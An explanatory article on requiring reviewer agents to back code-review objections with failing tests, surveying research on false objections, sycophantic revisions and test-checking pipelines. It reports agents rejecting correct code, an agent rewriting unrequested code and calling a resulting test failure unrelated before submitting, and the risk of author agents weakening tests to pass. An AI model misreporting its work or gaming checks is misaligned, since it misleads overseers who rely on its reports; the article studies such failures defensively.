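# Requiring reviewer agents to supply a failing test before a code change is accepted

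## What does the rule ask of a reviewer agent?

In code review, someone other than the author checks a change to a program before it is added to the main copy. Language-model agents, which read files, run commands and edit code largely on their own, now do both the writing and the reviewing, with separate agents for each.

One such review concerned python-telegram-bot, an open-source library for building chat bots. A proposed change added a check that should reject button layouts with more than two dimensions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, objected that the new line looked up the first button of the first row before making sure that there was a row. An empty list, `[]`, would therefore crash the function, which ought to return False. The objection sounds right, but so do many wrong ones. An agent on the receiving end could take it on trust or argue with it. It could also ask the reviewer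 to show the crash, and then the reviewer would have to hand over something like this:

```
def test_empty_keyboard():
    assert check_keyboard_type([]) is False
```

The objection stands if the function crashes when this runs, and is dropped if the function returns False. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which includes this case, similarly turns a human reviewer's complaint about the same line into a test that gives the function the malformed list `[1]` and expects False.

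The executable-evidence rule makes that request standing policy: **an objection from a reviewer agent counts only if it comes with a test or an input that makes the code fail in an actual run.**

### The parts of a review

A code change is a set of edits to a program's files, usually shown as removed and added lines. The parent version is the code before those edits, and the changed version is the code after them. On sites such as GitHub, an author proposes a change through a pull request, a page where others read the edits, comment on particular lines, and either merge the change into the shared code or reject it. The author agent writes or revises the change. The reviewer agent examines it and raises objections. An objection is any claim that something in the change is wrong and needs altering.

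A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of the code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, as the two lines above do. A project's tests form its test suite, which many teams run automatically on every change. At Google, tests of several components working together typically start when a change goes to a reviewer, according to *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026). Failures appear as comments next to the code, and the author must resolve them before submitting the change. So a failing test could already block a change, and the rule extends this to tests that a reviewer agent writes for that change. Since it is possible that nobody has read such a test, it should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which faulty or hostile code cannot reach other files, accounts or machines.

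A test is *fail-to-pass* if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites, in which uploaded files could end up with inconsistent access permissions. The test checked that a file's permission number was 420, which lets every user of the machine read the file. It failed on the old code, where the number was 384 (only the owner can read the file), and passed on the repaired code. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) explains that SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real repair tasks, pairs fail-to-pass tests with pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the repair and must still pass after it.

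A reviewer agent is in a more awkward position than the maker of a benchmark, because the alleged fault is in the changed version and no repair exists yet. When it objects, the reviewer can show only that the test fails. It can't show that the test passes on repaired code until the author agent has attempted a fix.

*Precision* is the share of accepted objections that are right, and *recall* is the share of real defects that accepted objections cover. Suppose a change contains eight real defects and the reviewer raises ten objections. Six objections each point to a different real defect, and the other four are mistaken. If the author accepts all ten, precision is 6/10, or 60%, and recall is 6/8, or 75%.

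### Why argument settles so little

The four mistaken objections in that example are false objections, meaning objections to correct code. People often call them hallucinated bugs. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers answer review agents, records one in which an agent warned that a change had removed required Java setup steps and would break the build. The developer replied that the steps had never existed. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that language models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when also asked for an explanation and a fix, so asking the reviewer to argue its case more fully is not a safe remedy.

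A developer who knows the project can dismiss such a comment in a sentence, but author agents tend to give in. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), simulated users complained to coding agents about correct work, usually in a brief remark that named no failing case. The agents made needless edits after 56% to 80% of these complaints, depending on the model and benchmark. In Bui's illustration, an agent whose code passes all 153 tests rewrites it after a complaint, and the new version fails three of them.

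When Bui had agents judge a finished change requirement by requirement, a bare complaint lowered their confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement, so it didn't help them find faults. Ordering agents to stand firm made them reject valid corrections too, at least on the exam questions where Bui tried it.

Bui's remedy is for the agent to write down what it has checked, and how sure it is, before it reads any feedback. If it then receives a vague complaint about a well-supported claim, it keeps its code and asks which case failed. Needless edits fell to between 23% and 50%. The remedy is similar to the executable-evidence rule, but Bui did not test the rule itself. The critics were simulated users rather than reviewer agents, and all the models were Google's Gemini models. The remedy combines the question with the written record, so the effect of the question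 alone is unknown. Bui also leaves more work to the author agent, which runs the check itself when given a specific complaint, whereas the rule requires the reviewer to supply a failing test.

Agents will edit good code even when nobody alleges a bug. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to refactor already clean programs ten turns in a row, restructuring the code without changing what it does. All five models kept editing. Some rewrote many times the original volume of code before they first paused, up to 31 times in the worst case, and models resumed editing after declaring the job done. The setup was deliberately demanding, but it suggests that an author agent will act on even a weak objection.

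A reviewer can also argue a critic out of a correct objection. In Qiu and Gill's *Adversarial Review* (2026), a critic agent checked each review before the author saw it. In one case the reviewer approved a change, the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, and the critic withdrew its objection. Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that the critic had to either cite code when it disagreed or label its point as a concern without code evidence, which the reviewer then had to settle by citing code. The F1 score of the reviews, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.457 to 0.533. This gain may be overstated, because it was measured on the same 100 pull requests whose failures had led to the new prompts. A citation also shows only that a line of code exists, so the agents can still argue about whether it misbehaves.

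A failing test lets the author agent judge an objection by running code rather than by how convincing the objection sounds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that software review in general replace claims a person has to take on trust with claims a person can run. Requiring a test also puts the burden of proof on the objector. This is reasonable because one failing input is enough to make a case against the code, while an author who had to show that no input ever crashes it would, for most programs, never finish.

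### Forerunners in human practice

Programmers have long asked people who report bugs for something similar. In an essay on reporting bugs, the programmer Simon Tatham writes that the aim of a report is to let the programmer see the program fail, either in person or by following careful instructions for reproducing the failure. The *Bug Writing Guidelines* for the bug tracker Bugzilla warn that an engineer who cannot see the bug will probably mark the report "WORKSFORME" or "INVALID" and move on.

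A second custom is to add a test with every bug fix. The developers of the database SQLite do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added tests that would expose it, a practice that has produced thousands of tests. *Acceptance Tests* (Wells, 1999) describes a similar rule in Extreme Programming, a software development method from the 1990s. A bug in a released product requires a test, preferably before debugging starts, so that the programmers have a failure to work on and can tell when they have fixed it. In both cases, the team fixing the bug must supply the test, and the person reporting it may send only a written description. The executable-evidence rule requires the test much earlier, before the report is considered.

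Programming contests are a closer parallel, because the objector has a motive to make false claims. In some online contests, participants who have locked in their own solution may open a rival's and try to break it. They earn points only if they submit an input on which it fails. *CodeHacker* (2026) has an agent imitate these attacks. A 2017 contest at the University of Maryland let student teams submit test cases as evidence of bugs in one another's programs, with a different format for each of four kinds of bug: wrong results, crashes, integrity breaches and confidentiality breaches.

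The closest parallel is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, for automated security systems. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a system scored for discovering a vulnerability only if it submitted a "proof of vulnerability", a string of input bytes that reliably crashed the program. A proof earned up to two points, while the system's own written description of the same flaw earned none.

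DARPA also penalized teams for proofs that failed to reproduce a crash, lightly for honest mistakes but heavily for blind guessing. It multiplied a team's points on each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time kept about 94% of its points, and one that was right one time in ten kept about 34%.

Some of DARPA's tasks put the competing systems in almost the same position as a reviewer agent. They supplied a program and a proposed change, and a crash counted only if it could not happen before the change. The faulty code could be old, so a crash still scored if the change only switched on a setting that exposed it. The contest had a large advantage over ordinary review because it dealt with crashes, which hardly anyone would defend as intended behaviour. Many objections in a pull request concern results that a reviewer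 can recognise as wrong only by knowing what the program was supposed to do.

### Three strengths of the rule

The strictest version of the rule requires a test for every objection. A team can instead require tests only for claims about behaviour, so that "this crashes on an empty list" needs a test but "this function's name is misleading" does not. It can also make tests optional and address objections that have them first.

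| Objection | Test always required | Test required for claims about behaviour | Test preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crashes on an empty list", with a failing test | Counts | Counts | Counts, high priority |
| "Crashes on an empty list", no test | Does not count | Does not count | Counts, low priority |
| "The function's name is misleading", no test | Does not count | Counts | Counts, low priority |

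DARPA scored discoveries strictly, while *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, uses the mildest form of the rule. It tells the agent that checks reported bugs not to reject one just because the agent could not build a working demonstration. The agent may confirm the bug by reasoning instead, but must then rate its confidence as low. Even with a working demonstration, the bug must also pass a separate check on whether the faulty code is reachable and how it behaves.

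A rule that requires evidence from a run also needs a default for when there is none. Under the executable-evidence rule, an inconclusive probe counts in favor of the code. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), the prompt for a checking agent similarly requires it to record which probe it ran and what the probe showed, and to report anything it could not run as "unverified". But that prompt treats work as unfinished if a probe was inconclusive, which leaves the burden of proof with the code's author. The choice of default matters most for faults that are real but hard to reproduce, and the case for each strength of the rule depends largely on how many of those there are.

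There appears to be no published experiment that runs the same reviewer agent with and without the rule, so most of the evidence has to come from closely related work. Three quantities matter there: how many false objections the rule removes, how many real defects it loses because the reviewer was right but could not produce a test, and how much extra work it creates. In the invented review above, suppose the rule throws out three of the four false objections and one of the six true ones. Precision rises from 60% to 83%, and recall drops from 75% to about 63%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed defect does compared with a needless rewrite. The extra work is getting the project running in a sandbox and writing a test that fails for the right reason, which the reviewer agent has to do for true objections as well as false ones.

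## How often do reviewer agents object to correct code, and what follows?

In published tests, language models reject from about 2% to more than 90% of correct programs. Much of the variation in this false-rejection rate comes from the choice of model and prompt. The rate differs from the share of objections that are false. A reviewer that seldom rejects correct code can still raise mostly false objections if nearly all the code it sees is correct.

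### When the reviewer can only read

Jin and Chen gave five models more than 700 small programming problems from three public benchmarks. Each problem had a correct solution and a buggy one. A model saw the written requirement and one of the solutions, could not run anything, and had to decide whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third for an explanation and corrected code. These are the false-rejection rates on MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks:

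| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 451 correct MBPP solutions, up from 184, but it also caught nearly all of the 19 buggy solutions it had previously accepted. The effect was much smaller for Gemini and Claude. Mistral rejected fewer correct solutions when it had to add only an explanation. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current reviewers.

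In 48% of the 4,190 explanations for false rejections, the model blamed the logic in general terms, often without naming an input on which the code would go wrong. Under the executable-evidence rule, the reviewer would have to supply such an input, and it probably could not. In another 14%, the model invented a requirement. The rule is weaker against these, because the reviewer can write a test for the invented requirement, and correct code will fail it.

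Jin and Chen also checked rejections by running code. Whenever a model rejected a solution and offered a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o, and overturned the rejection if the original passed. Averaged over the five models, the false-rejection rate fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, another of the benchmarks, and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, though most models let slightly more bugs through. This is encouraging for the rule, but the benchmark's tests already defined correct behaviour, whereas a reviewer agent looking at a new change has to work out the right result itself.

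*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar imbalance in hardware design. The benchmark contains 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. One module in each pair behaves correctly in simulation and the other fails, usually because of a real mistake by a code-generating model. Twelve models judged the modules against their specifications without a simulator. Eleven missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but false-rejection rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Together, the twelve models made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs.

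GPT-5.4 fell in between, rejecting 28.9% of correct modules. If it reviewed 600 modules, 100 of them faulty, it would reject about 145 correct modules and 97 faulty ones at its measured rates, so 60% of its rejections would be false. For Claude Haiku 5.5, about 9% would be false. Requiring evidence for rejections is therefore much more useful with some reviewers than with others.

In the false rejections, reviewers repeatedly misapplied Verilog's rules or invented requirements about timing or reset behaviour. A correct rejection could also rest on a false claim. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a broken reset, but they blamed legal syntax and did not mention the reset. An author agent that acted on such an objection would edit the wrong line.

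In Mahmud's tests of three models, taking the majority of five verdicts from the same model did not improve accuracy, because more than 90% of modules drew five identical votes. Weaker models were more accurate when they had to reason before giving a verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, rose from 70% to 86%. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, which may partly explain their result, since models in Mahmud's tests rarely reversed a verdict in the reasoning that followed it.

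Mahmud advises teams to combine different models or to settle disagreements by simulation, the circuit equivalent of running a test on a program. Simulation can also give wrong results. Mahmud excluded six pairs in which the supposedly faulty module was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of quirks in how the simulator handled delays and start-up. The modules were only 6 to 134 lines long, and many of the designs may have been in the models' training data. Longer designs drew the most false rejections, so the problem could well be worse on full-sized projects.

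### On real pull requests

Pressing a reviewer agent to find more bugs also produces more bad comments. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. One reviewer read each change once. The other used Reflexion, in which a model rechecks its own answer, and was told to look for bugs it had missed. A judge model then sorted the comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise (wrong, irrelevant or trivial comments).

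With GPT-5.2, the Reflexion reviewer raised the share of known bugs found from 27% to 33%, but it also raised the share of comments that were noise from 16% to 34%. The published rates imply ten more bugs found (57 instead of 47) and about 160 more noise comments (380 instead of 220). With the smaller GPT-5-mini, more than half of the Reflexion reviewer's comments were noise.

These figures are only a rough guide to false objections. Noise includes remarks that are true but trivial, which pushes the figure up. But the judge compared each comment with a description of the known bug and did not run any code, so some "valid suggestions" may be false objections that sounded right.

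Developers' replies give a rough idea of how often review agents object to correct code in everyday use. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,073 comments that CodeRabbit, a popular review agent, had left on open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers rejected 56% of them. About 24% of all comments were false positives, though the model GPT-5.1 did most of the classifying. In one case, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in code that fetched questions page by page. The developer replied that the loop would end because the server decides whether there is another page.

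Developers dismissed as invalid 36% of comments about how the code behaves and 25% of comments about maintainability. The higher rate matters here because claims about behaviour are the ones a test can check. Lin and colleagues counted only comments that a developer had answered, fewer than one in ten, so the rate among all comments may be quite different. Rejections also became less common over the two years.

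### When the reviewer can run the code

Reviewers that could run the code and write their own tests showed the reverse of the hardware result in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 agent-written patches to Django, each at three effort settings. Depending on the model and setting, they rejected 6% to 20% of the correct patches but accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong ones.

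The two studies are hard to compare. Shen and colleagues chose wrong patches that had already passed a benchmark's tests, so the faults were subtle. For many of them, it is debatable whether the task required the missing behaviour. The reviewers' instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Nobody ran the same models without tools, so it isn't clear whether running code kept false rejections low.

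Still, 216 of the 232 rejections already came with a concrete input and its output, or with a command and its result. Only 27 rejections were of correct patches. In 18 of those, the reviewer had found a real defect that the project's official fix shares, and in just one it described a defect that does not occur. Language models did this classification too, and no human checked it.

If current reviewers with tools generally behave like this, there are few hallucinated bugs left for the rule to remove. Most of the remaining false objections describe something the code really does. A reviewer could probably write a failing test for them, and the argument would then be about whether the behaviour is wrong, or whether this change ought to fix it.

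### What happens to the code

A false objection wastes little if the author agent dismisses it. But author agents often give in, as Bui's experiments showed, and each needless revision could break something.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, made a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise its solutions to 30 short repair tasks three times, whether or not they needed it. Even with up-to-date test results to work from, 82% of the solutions were correct after the first revision and only 67% after the second. Gao and colleagues describe this as a balance between repair and damage. Let *q* be the share of programs that are correct, *α* the chance that a revision repairs a faulty program, and *β* the chance that it breaks a correct one. One more revision then changes the share of correct programs by

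(1 − *q*)*α* − *qβ*

which is negative once *q* exceeds *α*/(*α* + *β*). Revision does more harm than good when most of the code is already right, unless the reviser rarely breaks anything.

In a second experiment, the larger Qwen2.5-14B received correct programs along with a report of test results, and it broke them much more often when the report was wrong. When the report was accurate, the model broke the program in 4 of 135 attempts. When the report showed the failures of an earlier, faulty version, it broke the program in 34 of 135.

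If a revision repairs half of all faulty programs, further revision with accurate reports becomes harmful only when more than 94% of programs are already correct. With outdated reports, the threshold is about 67%. Both models are small and old, and current ones presumably do less damage. But an outdated report is in effect a false objection backed by real test output, so the rule must require that the test fail on the current code.

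Edits that break nothing can still have drawbacks. In the refactoring sessions that Jiang and colleagues ran, most of the measurable improvement came in the first round. Later rounds added code and made parts of the program more dependent on one another, with little gain in quality.

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, reports an experiment in which one agent wrote a solution to a real programming task, a second reviewed it, and a third, the fixer, revised the code in response. The revisions did not significantly change the mean score, and in more than 70% of trials the score stayed exactly the same. Some reviews did help. In one task, the comments led every fixer to produce a version that passed a test the original had failed.

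Imbue then took 15 patches that passed all their tests. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them. It asked for more tests on six and pointed out real issues or possible edge cases in the other two. One patch was worse after the fixer responded. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but hallucinated bugs were evidently not the main problem.

A case from the web browser qutebrowser shows how a reasonable review comment can lead an agent to damage correct code. Claude Opus had correctly repaired a bug in how the program read colour values. The patch had no tests to guard against the bug's return, so the reviewer asked for some. The fixer, the weaker Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which nobody had asked for. An existing test then failed, but Sonnet declared the failure unrelated to its changes and submitted the code.

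Imbue calls this overreach, and found that longer reviews made it worse. Sonnet changed 46 lines on average after reading full review comments and 19 after reading summaries, while Opus changed about ten either way. In one task from Ansible, a tool for automating computer administration, the reviewer raised three minor issues. Sonnet changed four lines after reading the summary, and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. When given the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the code passed only 8 tests.

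The original prompt told the fixer to fix the issues in the review. Imbue tried telling it to address them only when it was confident that the fix was correct, and also tried other wordings that let it skip hard issues. All of these prompts reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its catastrophic regressions, while Opus's behavior changed little.

A strict executable-evidence rule would also have prevented the qutebrowser failure, though largely by accident. A request for more tests comes without a failing test, so the rule would have excluded it and the fixer would not have changed the code. The project would also have missed some useful tests. If the rule covered only claims about behaviour, it would have allowed the request, and the fixer could have done the same damage.

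The same could happen after a valid objection with a perfect failing test, because the test shows what is wrong but does not limit what else the fixer may rewrite. Limiting the rewrite requires a separate safeguard, such as Imbue's softer instructions or a ban on revisions that fail a test the previous version passed. Such a ban would have stopped the qutebrowser rewrite, because the project already had the test that exposed it.

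## How is an objection with a test checked, step by step?

A failing test can mislead an author agent as badly as a hallucinated bug if it ran on old code or failed for an unrelated reason. Something therefore has to check the test before the objection reaches the author agent. No published system appears to do this from start to finish for a reviewer agent's objections, but people who build benchmarks and test-writing agents have worked out most of the steps:

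1. The reviewer agent states its claim: the input that triggers the fault, what the code does with it, what the code ought to do, and where that expectation comes from.
2. The reviewer agent submits a test and the exact command that runs it. It changes no other file.
3. A neutral runner, meaning a program that neither agent controls, puts clean copies of the parent version and the changed version in a sandbox and runs the same test on both.
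4. The runner repeats the runs. If the results vary, it returns the test to the reviewer agent.
5. A checker compares the failure on the changed version with the claim.
6. If the two match, the runner freezes the test and sends the objection to the author agent. If not, it returns the objection with a reason, and the reviewer agent may try again a limited number of times.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for step 1, although it covers repairing reported bugs rather than reviewing changes. One agent writes a test from the bug report and another repairs the code. The test-writing agent submits each test with a "behavior contract" that names the function or command under test, the trigger, the expected behaviour and the evidence for it. The contract also lists readings of the report that the agent rejected and details that the test deliberately leaves open. A program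 checks that every field is filled in, but it can't check whether the contents are true.

The restrictions in step 2 stop an agent from making a test fail by breaking something. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write Java tests to expose planted bugs, lets them edit only test files, sets the command in advance and allows three attempts. Tao and colleagues allow five attempts and reject any command that runs a whole file or suite instead of the named tests, because an unrelated failure could otherwise be mistaken for evidence.

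A reviewer agent could also run the test and paste in the output, but the pasted output might come from an older copy of the code or be made up. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* classifies test output in an agent's own record as testimony and uses the term "grounded evidence" only for checks that the review pipeline ran.

### What the two runs can show

| Parent version | Changed version | What it can mean | What to do with the objection |
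|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The change broke something, or it altered this behaviour on purpose | Go on to step 4 |
| Fail | Fail | An old bug, an unfinished feature, a repair that did not work, or a broken test | Compare the two failures first |
| Fail | Pass | The change repaired or added the tested behaviour | Return it |
| Pass | Pass | The alleged fault does not occur, or the test misses it | Return it |

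Tests that pass on the parent version give the clearest evidence that the change caused the failure, but admitting only those tests would exclude most bugs in new features. If a change adds a function, any test of that function fails on the parent version because the function does not exist there.

The runner should record why the test failed on each version. If it failed on the parent version because a function was missing and on the changed version because the result was wrong, that is consistent with a bug in the new code. The same import error on both versions suggests a broken test. The same wrong result on both usually means the bug is older than the change, so the team can log it separately instead of making the change's author fix it.

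There is an exception when the change was supposed to fix that same bug. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, assembled 265 real code changes that contain security flaws. Where they could, they ran the same attack input on the parent version, the changed version and a later repaired version, and required the attack to work only on the changed version. In seven cases it also worked on the parent, because the change was an attempted repair or hardening that left the flaw reachable. Human adjudicators kept these cases only if the source code tied the remaining flaw to the attempted repair.

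Some runs produce no usable result. Yang and colleagues do not count build failures, unrelated crashes or timeouts as evidence, and Tao and colleagues separate operational errors from real failures by looking at the cause. The exit code, the number a command returns when it finishes, is not enough to tell them apart. In one of their Django cases, the test passed on the repaired code, but the command still reported an error because a later clean-up step failed.

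### Random and irrelevant failures

Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on the network or the clock. Suppose such a test fails with probability *p* on every run, whichever version it runs on. With one run per version, the chance that it passes on the parent version and fails on the changed version is

*p*(1 − *p*)

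which can be as high as 25%. If the runner makes *n* runs per version, and requires every parent run to pass and every changed run to fail, the chance becomes

[*p*(1 − *p*)]ⁿ

With three runs per version, a test that fails at random has at most a 1.6% chance of getting through the check. The protection is weaker for code that the parent version lacks, because only the runs on the changed version help. A test that fails half the time would then have a 12.5% chance of getting through.

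These figures assume that the runs are independent. Three runs during the same network outage are not independent, so the runner should alternate between the versions instead of finishing one before starting the other. The requirement also rejects objections about real faults that appear only on some runs.

A test can fail every time and still have nothing to do with the claim. *Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes tests from bug reports and checks for this problem. After each failing run, a language model labels the failure as a compilation error, a crash or a failed assertion, and judges whether the reported bug caused it. If the model judges that it didn't, the tool revises the test and runs it again, for up to 20 rounds. *ReProAgent* (2026) makes a similar check by comparing the report, the test and the result of the run.

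That judgment can be wrong. One report was a request for a setting in Sphinx, a documentation generator, to cover an extra section of the page. Nashid and colleagues' tool wrote a test whose assertion failed, and classified the failure as a direct match for the report. But the test still failed after the developers' real fix. A test can fail on the right feature because it expects the wrong result.

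The checker also shouldn't reject an objection over a minor error. *PROBE* tells its checking agent to correct a wrong line number instead of rejecting the finding, and to cite specific code whenever it rejects one. A reviewer agent given such a reason can fix the test or drop the claim.

### The keyboard check, step by step

The human reviewer in the keyboard example complained about `[1]`, a keyboard whose only "row" is a number. The new line looks up `keyboard[0][0]` without checking that each row is a sequence (an ordered collection such as a list).

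The claim in step 1 is that `check_keyboard_type([1])` raises an exception when it should return False. The python-telegram-bot documentation describes a keyboard as a sequence of rows, each a sequence of buttons. The number 1 is not a sequence, so `[1]` is not a valid keyboard. The function is internal and undocumented, so the correct return value has to be inferred from the surrounding code. According to Codex's comment on the same change, the code that builds keyboards turns a False into a clear error message for the user.

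For step 2, a shortened form of the test that Zhang and colleagues give is:

```
def test_check_keyboard():
    assert check_keyboard_type([1]) is False
```

Step 3 runs it on the parent and changed versions. The last row of this table has to wait for a repair:

| Version | What the call does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Probably returns False | Pass |
| Changed | Raises a `TypeError` | Fail |
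| Repaired | Returns False | Pass |

The result for the parent version is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues ran their tests only on the changed version and the later repaired one. The human reviewer wrote that the call would raise an exception "with this addition", which implies that it did not do so before. If the parent version also raises an exception, the objection concerns a bug that existed before the change.

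Step 4 should reveal no problems, because the function only inspects its argument and uses no network, clock or random numbers. In step 5, the checker should find a `TypeError` at the lookup, since Python can't take the first element of a number, and this matches the claim. If the reviewer agent had misspelt the function's name, the test would also have failed, but with a `NameError` on both versions. The original test catches every exception, so the log needs to preserve the exception's type. In step 6, the runner freezes the test and sends the objection to the author agent.

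Steps 3 and 4 are mechanical. Step 5 takes a little judgment, but choosing the expected value in step 1 takes the most. That choice is easy here because `[1]` is clearly not a keyboard. Codex also mentioned the empty list in its objection, and that case is harder. An empty list is arguably a sequence of rows with no rows in it, so the documentation does not clearly require False. A crash would be wrong on either reading. A careful reviewer agent would therefore write a test that requires only that the function return without an exception, unless it could find a better source for the expected value.

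### Only half of fail-to-pass can be checked at first

Zhang and colleagues could fill in the last row of that table because the developers had already fixed the code in response to the human reviewer's comment. They kept a test only if it failed on the code as proposed and passed on the fixed code. If a test didn't meet both conditions, the language model that wrote it received the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts in total. A reviewer agent has no fixed code to run its test on, so checking that the test passes has to wait until the author agent repairs the code.

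A pass on the parent version shows that the test works and that at least one version of the project satisfies it, but a correct repair may still fail it. Suppose a change is meant to reject three-dimensional keyboards, and a reviewer agent that doesn't know this writes a test that expects one to be accepted. The test passes on the parent version and fails on the changed version, but it will also fail on every correct repair.

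Tao and colleagues have the same problem, since their test-writing agent also works before any repair exists. They accept a test if it fails cleanly on the faulty code. They used a reference repair only afterwards, to measure quality, and found that the agent had produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code for 22% to 88% of bug reports, depending on the model.

Admission should therefore be provisional. After the author agent revises the code, the runner applies the frozen test and the project's existing tests to the new version. If the frozen test now passes, it has the fail-to-pass property, although the author agent may have satisfied it without repairing the fault. If it still fails, either the repair or the test is wrong, and the result alone does not show which. In the Sphinx case the repair was right, and an author agent that had to keep revising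 until the test passed would have replaced correct code with something else. The number of revisions therefore needs a limit, which Tao and colleagues set at five.

### Systems that already run tests on both versions

The closest existing system, described in *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026), serves a different purpose. Its agent writes tests for pull requests, many of which arrive without any. The agent works in a copy of the project that includes the change but not the project's history or the developers' tests for that change. It may add tests only in new files. To check its tests, the agent calls a tool that copies them to a second workspace, runs them on the changed version and then on the parent version, and returns the full output.

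The tool also reports what went wrong. If no test passes on the changed version, it reports that the agent's assertions are probably mistaken. If the tests pass on both versions, it reports that they are too general to detect the change. In one example, a pull request corrected how SymPy, a mathematics library, compares 0.0 with other values. The agent's first tests did not pass on the changed version, and its next ones passed on both versions. The agent then tightened an assertion and got a valid test.

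Haratian and colleagues tried this on 426 pull requests to Python projects. Using GPT-4o, the agent produced at least one valid test for 62% of the pull requests, compared with 35% for an earlier tool, BLAST, using the same model. Using GPT-5 mini, the agent did so for 90%, at about four cents per pull request. Running tests on both versions therefore appears practical, though the benchmark supplied a working environment for every project, which a reviewer agent may not have.

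A valid test in ADAPT fails on the parent version and passes on the changed version, which is the opposite of what a reviewer agent needs. Haratian and colleagues treat the changed code as the specification because they want to protect its new behaviour from later edits. They note that their criterion measures whether a test is sensitive to the change, not whether the change is correct. They ran each test once per version, which they acknowledge can misclassify flaky tests.

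In the keyboard example, a test that a three-dimensional keyboard is rejected would be valid in ADAPT. The reviewer's test with `[1]` would be invalid because it fails on the changed version, and the tool would prompt the agent to correct the test's assertions. The agent could then write a test that expects the `TypeError`. That test would pass on the changed version and fail on a parent version that returned False, so it would meet the criterion while treating the bug as correct behavior. A team that used such a tool to check objections would have to reverse the tool's criterion.

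One of Meta's systems writes tests to protect code against future bugs. It discards any test that fails on the proposed change, because a failing test could not be merged. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) searches these discarded tests for ones that pass on the parent version, and counts each as a *weak catch*. Reviewers need this kind of test, which passes before the change and fails after it.

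*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which a weak catch is any test that fails on the revision being examined. It is a *strong catch* if the oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an observed output is right or wrong, confirms that the failure is a real fault. The neutral runner can find weak catches automatically, but confirming that one is strong requires somebody who knows what the code should have done.

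### Who sets the expected value, and who may edit the test

The reviewer agent should write the expected value, since it is making the claim. But it should take that value from a source other than the code under review, such as the task description, the documentation, an existing test, or behaviour of the parent version that the change wasn't meant to alter.

The author agent is a poor choice because it is likely to repeat its own mistake. Tao and colleagues give the example of a function that breaks only on an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case fixes the function for ordinary lists, writes a test that uses one, and sees it pass. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it can overlook the empty list in those too.

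After a test is admitted, neither the author agent nor the reviewer agent should be able to edit it alone. The author could weaken the test until the code passed, and the reviewer could prolong its objection indefinitely by adding new demands after every repair. Tao and colleagues give the test-writing agent and the repair agent separate write permissions, so the repair agent can change only the program. During training, a repair agent that modified a test earned no reward.

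A frozen test may still be wrong, so the author agent needs some way to contest it. The repair agent in *ExecCritic* may submit its code while the test is still failing. Tao and colleagues tell the agent that the test could be incomplete, too specific or mistaken, and that it should weigh the result against the original bug report. They can allow this because a separate official evaluation decides whether the repair was correct. In ordinary review, an author agent with the same freedom could ignore valid objections. It would be safer to send the dispute to a human maintainer or a third agent, who can compare the test's expected value with its stated source. A corrected test would go through the procedure again from step 1.

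The repair agent sees the failing test's output but not its code, which makes it harder to write a repair that fits only that test. In review, though, an author agent can't contest an expected value it hasn't seen. The runner could show the author agent the claim, the expected value and the source of that value while still hiding the test's code, but for a test as short as the keyboard one, these would reveal most of the test.

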